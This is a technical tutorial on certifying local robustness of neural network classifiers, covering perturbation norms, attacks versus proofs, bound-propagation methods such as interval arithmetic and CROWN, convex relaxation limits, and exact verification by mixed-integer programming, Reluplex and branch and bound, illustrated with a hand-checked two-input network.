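# Local robustness certification of neural networks and what it shows about the inputs a decision depends on

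## What it means for a classifier to be locally robust

A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for that input and every input close to it. Certifying local robustness means proving this mathematically for one trained network, one input and one stated distance. The subject grew out of research on machine learning security, and much of the interest now comes from fields where a wrong answer can be fatal, such as aircraft collision avoidance and medical imaging. The same proofs can also help explain a decision by showing which parts of the input it depends on.

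A classifier here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use as a first test, each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the list has 784 entries, each a brightness between 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier returns ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and predicts the digit with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If "3" gets 7.1 and the runner-up "8" gets 5.6, the margin is 1.5, and a change to the picture can alter the prediction only if it eliminates this lead. A neural network computes its scores in layers that alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

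In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers with excellent test results changed their answers when an image was altered too slightly for a person to see. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently shown something similar for neural networks and for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier (recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guarantees by Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Networks with a different architecture or different training data often misclassified the same altered images too.

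*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes a classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes to the way those changes add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, a tenth of the pixel's range, the sum grows by 7.84. The paper tested this on a one-layer model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After a change of 0.25 per pixel, the error rate was 99%, though people could still read the digits easily. GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, gave a different answer for one picture after a change of 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

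### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses four measures of how close two inputs are. Each summarizes the list of changes to the input as one number. The table applies them to two different changes to an MNIST digit.

| Measure | What it computes | Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | One pixel switched from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | the largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |
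| L_2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 2.8 | 1 |
| L_1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| L_0 | the number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |

The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original, and ε is its radius. An L_∞ ball lets every pixel move by up to ε at once but lets no pixel move further. An L_1 ball works like a total budget, which a change may spend on one pixel or spread over all of them. The L_2 ball is also a shared budget, but squaring makes small changes cheap, so a faint alteration of the whole picture uses up less of it. An L_0 ball of radius 5 lets any five pixels take any values at all, while the rest stay as they were. (Strictly speaking L_0 is a count and not a norm, but everyone files it with the others.)

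With only two inputs, one can draw these regions. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ balls as a diamond, a circle and a square. The L_0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of two lines through the original point. It is not convex, because the midpoint between a point on one line and a point on the other, both other than the original point, changes both inputs and so falls outside the ball. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that this is a problem because the methods that scale best work with convex shapes, so they have to cover the L_0 ball with something larger.

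None of the four distance measures captures what looks similar to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made this point about L_0, L_2 and L_∞, but used them because most earlier work had. A proof of robustness within an L_∞ ball covers only that ball, and the choice of ball needs a separate justification.

### The definition

Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts at x. The network is locally robust at the input x₀, for the norm L_p and the radius ε, when

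F(x′) = F(x₀) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖_p ≤ ε.

The margin gives an equivalent statement that is easier to compute with. Take the class that the network predicts at x₀, and at every point of the ball subtract the highest other score from the score of that class. If the smallest value anywhere in the ball is positive, the decision holds throughout. If it is negative, some point in the ball gets a different class. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) put it in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the whole problem reduces to the sign of one minimum. (A minimum of exactly zero means a tie between two classes, which certifies nothing.)

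Testing cannot establish local robustness in practice, because the definition covers every picture in the ball and there are too many to try. With an L_∞ radius of 8/255, each pixel of an MNIST digit can move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps up or down. Each pixel then has up to 17 possible values, so the ball holds up to 17^784 different pictures, a number with 965 digits. The property is also local, so a proof for one picture of a 3 establishes nothing about another picture of a 3.

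### Attack, proof and correctness

People often confuse three claims about a network's answer on some input: that nobody has found a nearby input that changes the answer, that no such input exists, and that the answer is right.

The first claim comes from attacks, which are programs that search for a counterexample. An attack typically starts at the original input, works out which small changes reduce the margin fastest, and takes steps in that direction without leaving the ball. If it reaches a point with a different class, that point settles the question, because anyone can check it by measuring its distance from the original input and running the network on it. If the attack finds nothing, the question stays open, because either no counterexample exists or the search was too poor to find one.

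Defences that withstand one set of attacks can fail against better ones. Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Eight years later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested another defence at an L_∞ radius of 8/255. Under a standard suite of attacks, it had kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. Better attacks on the same defence lowered those figures to 11% and 14%. Attackers also make mistakes. A bug in an earlier version of the same evaluation had produced changes ten times larger than the radius allowed, so those supposed counterexamples lay outside the ball.

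Random testing is weaker still, because random nudges mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, while an attack chooses nudges that all push the sum in the same direction. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) sampled random points from the balls around images of clothing and traffic signs. One version of the robustness requirement held at 100% of these points and another at more than 98%. For networks with ordinary training, a verifier could prove robustness at no more than 1.5% of the images. These results aren't directly comparable, since a failed proof doesn't show that a counterexample exists, but Casadio and colleagues considered the sampled figures deceptively high and left them out of their detailed comparison.

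A proof covers every point in the ball, including those that no attack has tried. Proofs therefore give a lower bound on the number of images at which a network is robust, and attacks give an upper bound. If an attack breaks 30 images out of 100 and a verifier proves robustness at 55, the network is robust at between 55 and 70 images, and the status of the remaining 15 is unknown.

A locally robust classifier can still be wrong, because the definition compares the network's answer at x′ with its answer at x₀, not with the true label. A classifier that answers "3" to every picture of a digit is locally robust at every input and every radius, but it misclassifies nine of the ten digits. Brau and colleagues point out that if a real network is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

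High accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They tried to certify each network at the same 100 test images, with an L_∞ radius of 0.007. The average success rate was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Some of the failures may be timeouts, since the verifier had five minutes per image, but such a wide spread among networks with almost the same accuracy means that accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness one can prove.

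If the radius is large enough, the correct label may change within the ball. For example, a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8, and a network that still classifies the image as a 3 is stable but wrong. Nobody has true labels for every point in a ball, so in practice researchers assume that the original input's label applies to its neighbours, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out.

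### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input, a norm and a radius, and tries to prove local robustness or find a counterexample. It can also end with no verdict. A proof of local robustness at one input is called a certificate.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust case robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. An incomplete verifier can fail to verify a network that is robust, which *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a false alarm. The worst-case running time of a complete verifier grows exponentially with the size of the network, so complete verifiers are run with a time limit and sometimes stop without an answer.

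A wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict in either direction, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong verdict. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) also explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

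To rate a whole network, researchers repeat the check over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, at a stated norm and radius. Suppose a network classifies 97 of 100 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 60 of those and one of the three misclassified images. The certified accuracy is 60%, because the misclassified image does not count even though it was certified. This figure is a lower bound on the share of test images where the network is both correct and robust, and a stronger verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

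The methods described so far take an input and a radius, and return yes, no or unknown. Other methods take only the input and return a radius within which the classifier's answer cannot change. For a linear classifier with two classes, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives this radius in the L_2 norm as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For most networks, no such formula gives the exact radius, and these methods return one that is safe but smaller than the true one.

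A yes-or-no verifier can be used to find a robustness radius by bisection, as in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one, so the search repeatedly halves the interval between a radius that passed and one that failed. The result approaches the exact radius if the verifier is complete. An incomplete verifier gives a lower value, and the shortfall depends on how weak the verifier is.

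### A network small enough to check by hand

Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Class A scores 1.5 + h1 and class B scores h2, so the margin of A over B is g = 1.5 + h1 − h2. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the scores are 2.5 and 1, and the network outputs class A with a margin of 1.5.

Now let both inputs move by up to ε, which is the L_∞ ball around (1, 0). How small can g get? If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is zero and g is at least 1.5, so there is nothing to worry about. Otherwise h2 equals x1 − x2 exactly. A ReLU never returns less than its input, so h1 is at least x1 + x2, and therefore

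g ≥ 1.5 + (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 1.5 + 2·x2.

Since x2 cannot go below −ε, g cannot go below 1.5 − 2ε. It reaches this value at (1 + ε, −ε), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 1 + 2ε. The smallest margin over the ball is therefore 1.5 − 2ε, and the decision is robust exactly when ε is below 0.75. The L_1 and L_2 balls give the same limit here, because moving x2 alone is the shortest way to change the answer.

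At ε = 0.8, the point (1, −0.8) is a counterexample, with h1 = 0.2, h2 = 1.8 and g = −0.1, which is class B. But only about 2% of the square around (1, 0) gets class B, so even with only two inputs, a tester who tried twenty random points would miss that region about two times in three. The calculation also does not depend on the true class of (1, 0). If the right answer there is B, the network is wrong, and the proof shows that it stays wrong at every point within any radius below 0.75.

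Suppose next that only x1 may vary and x2 stays at 0. The two hidden units are then always equal, and g stays at 1.5 however far x1 moves. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) use this kind of restriction in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, where each verifier query specifies which inputs may vary as well as the radius. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, the inputs held fixed are enough to determine it within the ball, and later sections call them a sufficient set. The proof for x1 holds only while x2 stays at 0. With x2 at −0.8, the network picks class A when x1 is 0.2 and class B when x1 is 1. A proof that the answer is invariant to changes in some inputs therefore shows that it does not depend on those changes within the ball, provided the other inputs keep their values.

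## Bounding a network's outputs over the whole ball

The example network in the previous section was small enough for its smallest margin to be found by hand, but for ReLU networks in general this problem is NP-complete. It takes less computation to find a lower bound, a number that provably does not exceed the smallest margin in the ball. If the lower bound is positive, the verifier issues a certificate, and otherwise it returns "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies three standard methods of this kind, interval bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN, as sound but incomplete.

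The methods differ in how far their bounds fall below the true minimum, as the example network shows. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its margin is g = 1.5 + h1 − h2. In the L_∞ ball of radius ε around (1, 0), the smallest margin is 0.3 at ε = 0.6 and 0.1 at ε = 0.7. Both margins are positive, so the network is robust at both radii and an exact method would certify both.

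### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method computes an interval for every number in the network, working from the input to the output. At ε = 0.6, x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. So x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.2 and 2.2. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the next interval, and h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.2. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 + 0 − 2.2 = −0.7, which doesn't prove that it stays positive. At ε = 0.7 the same steps give −0.9.

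This costs little more than running the network twice, but it treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently. The bound of −0.9 combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 2.4. The nearest input that produces both values is (1.2, −1.2), at a distance of 1.2, far outside the ball. As a result, intervals certify the example only up to a radius of 0.375, half the true limit of 0.75. In a deep network the loss also accumulates, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. (Training can produce networks on which interval bounds work well, as a later section explains.)

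### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bound propagation encloses each hidden unit between two linear functions of its input instead of two constants. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced a widely used version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, bounds ReLUs in essentially the same way.

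Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear and cause no error. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, its graph bends at zero, and two lines enclose it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ α·z, for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the graph.

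In the example at ε = 0.7, both ReLUs have l = −0.4 and u = 2.4. The upper line is 0.857·z + 0.343, and CROWN's lower line is z.

The next step is backward substitution. The verifier starts from the margin and replaces each hidden unit with one of its lines: the lower line if the unit has a positive coefficient, the upper line if it has a negative one. Either replacement can only lower the expression. Here h1 gets its lower line and h2 its upper line, so

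g ≥ 1.5 + (x1 + x2) − 0.857·(x1 − x2) − 0.343 = 1.157 + 0.143·x1 + 1.857·x2.

The two x1 terms nearly cancel. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it bounds h1 and h2 separately. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

Backward substitution should start from the difference of the two scores. If the verifier bounds them separately, it gets a lower bound of 1.5 for class A and an upper bound of 2.4 for class B. The lower bound on the difference is then −0.9, which is no better than interval arithmetic gives. Verifiers therefore build the subtraction into the last layer. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a form of CROWN for cases where one party owns the network, another owns the input, and neither wants to reveal what it owns. With ten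 classes, the verifier has to bound nine such differences, one for each rival class.

Computing the lines also requires l and u for every hidden unit. CROWN computes these bounds by running the same procedure on each unit as if it were the output. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, while Reluplex, an exact verifier, could take several hours for a network with 300.

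### From a linear bound to a number

After the substitution, the verifier has a bound of the form g(x) ≥ a·x + c, where a is a list with one coefficient per input. Its smallest value over an L_p ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed formula:

a·x₀ + c − ε·‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The L_q norm, called the dual of the L_p norm, measures how much a move of L_p size 1 can change a linear function when it is applied to the function's coefficients. In an L_∞ ball every input can move by ε at once, so the largest change is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is their L_1 norm. In an L_1 ball the worst move changes only the input whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, which gives the L_∞ norm. The L_2 norm is its own dual because the worst move in an L_2 ball points directly opposite the gradient, and the resulting change is ε times the gradient's L_2 norm.

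For the example at ε = 0.7, the linear bound equals 1.3 at (1, 0) and its coefficients add up to 2, so the result is 1.3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.1. At ε = 0.6, the same steps give 1.4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2. This is positive, so it certifies a case that interval bounds could not.

The norm also affects the hidden layers, through l and u. The sum x1 + x2 can move by 2ε in the L_∞ ball, about 1.41ε in the L_2 ball and ε in the L_1 ball. At a radius of 0.7, its lowest value is about 0.01 in the L_2 ball and 0.3 in the L_1 ball, and x1 − x2 has the same lowest values. Both ReLUs are therefore stable in these two balls, and the bound equals the true minimum of 0.1. So the same method certifies the L_1 and L_2 balls of radius 0.7 but not the L_∞ ball.

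On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.010 in the L_∞ norm, 0.23 in L_2 and 1.9 in L_1, in under four seconds per image. The L_∞ radius is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. These averages cover only one randomly chosen rival class per image, and ruling out all nine could not make them larger.

The final bound has one term per input pixel, and each term shows how far that pixel could lower the bound. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms to free many pixels at once when computing explanations, as a later section describes.

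### Choosing the slopes

CROWN's rule sets α for each ReLU separately, without regard to the margin. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. In each round, it computes the bound, works out how a small change in each slope would affect it, moves every slope in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of rounds without losing soundness. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no rounds and every slope set to 0 or 1. Each round requires a full backward pass through the network.

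In the example at ε = 0.7, only the lower slope α of h1 affects the bound, which is α − 0.9 for slopes up to 6/7 and 0.3 − 0.4·α for larger ones. A slope of 0 gives −0.9, the same as intervals. The best slope, 6/7, gives about −0.043, which is still negative, so this robust case remains unproved.

| Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.7 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.375 |
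| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.667 |
| Linear bounds, best lower slope | 0.217 | −0.043 | 0.683 |
| True minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The remaining loss comes from the upper line of h2. At the input (0.7, −0.7), for instance, h2 is 1.4 but the upper line gives 1.543, and this difference of 0.143 is the whole gap between −0.043 and 0.1. The line is that high because it has to hold for every value of x1 − x2 from −0.4 to 2.4. But when x2 is −0.7, x1 − x2 is at least 1.0, so h2 equals x1 − x2 and needs no enclosing line. The method loses this information when it reduces the ReLU's input to a single interval.

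### Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

Some of these methods come from abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation used in program analysis. The analysis runs a program on a simple shape that contains all the inputs of interest, rather than on a single input. Each step takes a shape that contains every possible value before the step and returns one that contains every possible value after it. If every step is sound in this sense, so is the whole analysis. Timon Gehr and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2018 with a system called AI². Interval bound propagation is the version in which all the shapes are boxes.

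Zonotopes are more precise than boxes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example at ε = 0.7, x1 is 1 + 0.7·e1 and x2 is 0.7·e2, where e1 and e2 can take any value between −1 and 1. Then x1 + x2 is 1 + 0.7·e1 + 0.7·e2, and x1 − x2 is 1 + 0.7·e1 − 0.7·e2. The zonotope records that both rise and fall with e1, which a box cannot do.

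A weighted sum maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but an unstable ReLU generally doesn't. DeepZ, a successor to AI², therefore encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new variable to cover the gap between them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that this is equivalent to using linear upper and lower bounds, both with slope u / (u − l).

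In the example that slope is 6/7, so the zonotope gives a bound of −0.043, which is better than the bound from CROWN's rule. But CROWN's freedom to choose the slope helped on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, which, like the zonotope, uses equal slopes. CROWN's average certified radii were 19% to 26% larger on networks with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

### The convex relaxation barrier

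A linear program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, so it can use both lower edges of an unstable ReLU at once, requiring the output to be at least 0 and at least z. Together with the upper line, these two constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than a linear program with the tightest triangle for every ReLU. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the example at ε = 0.7, this limit is −0.043.

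α-CROWN stays within this limit. As Xu and colleagues explain, for given values of l and u in the hidden layers, its best slopes match the linear program. It can beat a linear program that takes l and u from a cheaper method, because it can improve those values too. But the program that defines the barrier also computes the best l and u for every neuron.

To measure how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for every neuron, which took a total of more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their bounds on the robust error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists within the L_∞ radius. Attacks give the lower bounds, and proofs give the upper bounds.

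| Training method | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, that computation certified about 10% more of the images than the fast method did. The exact solver certified another 27%, and no choice of lines could have proved those images robust. The network trained for certification has almost no such gap, so the severity of the barrier depends heavily on the network.

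Salman and colleagues also compared radii, though on only ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks without certified training, the smallest change an attack needed was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the linear programs could certify. Part of that gap may be due to weak attacks, since nobody computed the true radius.

One way past the barrier is to split an unstable ReLU into its two linear cases and bound each separately, which the next section describes. Another is to use a tighter relaxation.

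### Relaxations that keep more of the links

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but bounds it using all the values that feed its weighted sum, where the triangle uses only the sum. In the example at ε = 0.7, this permits the bound

h2 ≤ x1 − (5/7)·x2 + 0.2.

It is enough to check the four corners of the ball, because h2 is a convex function of the inputs, and a linear function that is at least as high at every corner is at least as high everywhere between them. Combined with h1 ≥ x1 + x2, this gives

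g ≥ 1.3 + (12/7)·x2 ≥ 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1.

That is the true minimum, so the verifier can now certify the case that failed for every choice of slopes. But the number of possible bounds of this kind grows exponentially with the number of values feeding the neuron, so the verifier has to search for a useful one. In tests, a fast propagation method that used such a search did better than the best possible method within the barrier.

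Multi-neuron relaxations instead add constraints that apply to several ReLUs jointly, for instance by limiting how large one ReLU's output can be while another's is small. A layer of 100 ReLUs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a verifier has to choose which groups to constrain.

Semidefinite relaxations constrain all pairs of values together. They start from an exact description of the ReLU, which splits its input into a positive part and a negative part. Neither part can be below zero, and their product is zero because at least one of them is always zero. The relaxation puts the products of all pairs of values in one matrix, treats its entries as unknowns, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Every true matrix of products meets this condition, but so do some other matrices. The relaxation is often tighter than the triangle, but Salman and colleagues note that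 the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, study a tighter version of the semidefinite relaxation, called the doubly non-negative relaxation. It also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative, which holds for true products because the values being multiplied are never negative. Requiring complete positivity, a stronger condition, would make the bound exact, but checking that condition is NP-hard. They tested small networks with random weights. With two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation was often far from it.

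The doubly non-negative relaxation needs a lot of memory and computation. Its matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The faster solver in *(DNN)^2* can stop at a point that is not the minimum, and the value there is not a valid lower bound. A separate check detects this, but as implemented it requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks.

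Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, put the practical limit of semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation scales to millions. Their method is a compromise between the two for L_2 balls, which are especially difficult for bound propagation. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for a layer of 100 neurons. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, derives its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation that accounts for the ball's round shape, then applies the usual backward substitution. The new version also tracks how a layer's weights stretch and rotate that shape.

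On an ordinarily trained MNIST network at an L_2 radius of 0.15, α-CROWN certified 3% of the images, SDP-CROWN 42% and the new method 69%, taking about 2, 8 and 10 seconds per image. Attacks failed on 98% of the images, which is the most any method could certify, so 29% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. On one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 32/255, the three methods certified 0.5%, 9% and 39.5%, and attacks failed on 63.5%. The new method took about 25 seconds per image on that network, ten times as long as α-CROWN.

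### When the ball is not convex

The dual-norm formula covers L_p balls with p ≥ 1, but not the non-convex L_0 ball, in which up to t pixels can change. The smallest box containing the L_0 ball is the set of all possible images, so it can't be used to certify a useful network, which must give different answers to some of those images.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the convex hull of the L_0 ball, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull contains every valid image whose pixel changes add up to at most t, when each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A pixel pushed all the way to black or white therefore counts as 1.

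A linear function has the same minimum over the ball as over its hull, and this minimum is easy to compute. The verifier finds how much each pixel could lower the function on its own, then subtracts the t largest drops from the function's value at the original point. For example, 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3 equals 3.95 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65). If each input can range from −1 to 1, the largest possible drops are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. When any two inputs may change, the minimum is 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6. Letting all three change, as the box does, gives −12.

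A looser shape doesn't require each pixel to stay within its valid range. When there are many pixels, its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but its bound is much worse, −19.15 in this example. The extra volume lies in long, sharp corners, and a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner.

Even with the exact hull, a proof by linear bounds has to cover images outside the ball. When only one pixel may change (t = 1), the hull still includes images where ten pixels each move a tenth of the way. In tests with t = 1, the method certified 94 of the 97 robust images for one MNIST network, but none of the 94 robust images for a larger one. It also certified none for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

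The bound is more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier for L_0 balls. An MNIST image has 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one. CoVerD covers them with larger groups of pixels and tries to prove robustness for each group, splitting any group where the proof fails. It used to let every pixel in a group vary at once, but the new bound lets only t of them vary, so the proof succeeds for larger groups and CoVerD needs fewer of them. On the hardest benchmarks with robust images, the new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. CoVerD was slower with the bound on some easier cases, which took only minutes either way.

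## Exact verification by search, and its cost

In the example network at ε = 0.7, the smallest margin is 0.1, but linear bounds with the best slopes only show that it is at least −0.043. A complete verifier closes this gap by search. It treats the two signs of an unstable ReLU's input separately, so that ReLU no longer needs to be approximated. With 100 unstable ReLUs, however, there can be up to 2^100 combinations of signs, about 10^30, and complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

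### A binary variable for each unstable ReLU

One approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Vincent Tjeng and colleagues (2019) put robustness into this form. Suppose a ReLU has output y and an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

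y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, which with y ≥ z forces y = z. If a is 0, the line above it becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0, and y ≥ z then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. The rest of the network is already linear, so the solver can minimize the margin itself rather than a bound on it. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, which is why verifiers compute good values of l and u first.

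If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same four constraints describe the triangle from the previous section. Solvers usually start from this easier problem. In the example at ε = 0.7, its minimum is −0.043, with a at about 0.64 for h2, which matches neither of the ReLU's two cases. When the solver requires a to be 0 or 1, the minimum rises to 0.1.

The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the total running time by verifying several images together. Their verifier, BaVerLy, follows each image's ball separately to an intermediate layer, where images of the same class tend to have more similar representations, and merges the balls with similar patterns of active ReLUs. It does not merge them at the input because even the two closest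 images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in the L_∞ norm, far more than the usual radius. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy uses the solver's result to identify one suspect ball, checks it alone, and continues with the others. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images one by one, and it reduced the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, searches directly for a counterexample. It is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that combines logical case analysis with a method for a particular kind of arithmetic. Reluplex handles linear arithmetic using the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

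Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. In the example, it would search for a point in the ball with a margin of zero or less. The linear constraints alone allow x = (1, 0) with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.5, which gives a margin of exactly 0. But both ReLUs have an input of 1 at this point, so both outputs should be 1. The solver repairs one of them, say by raising h1 to 1. That raises the margin to 1, so the solver has to change another variable to bring it back to zero or less. If the repairs end with every ReLU correct, the solver has found a counterexample. If it has to repair the same ReLU too many times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign of that ReLU's input, and continues with each. If every case is impossible, the network is robust.

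Splitting only as a last resort keeps the number of cases down. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still broadly works this way. Newer versions add up how far each ReLU's output is from its correct value and try to reduce the total to zero, which also helps them choose the next ReLU to split.

### Branch and bound

Most of today's complete verifiers use branch and bound. Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed that the SMT and mixed-integer approaches fit the same scheme. It works on a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole ball:

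1. Take a subproblem and compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, this subproblem is finished.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, for instance with an attack. If the search finds one, stop, because the network is not robust.
3. Choose a ReLU that is still unstable.
4. Split the subproblem into two. In one, the ReLU's input is at least zero and the output equals the input. In the other, the input is at most zero and the output is zero. Put both on the list and return to step 1.

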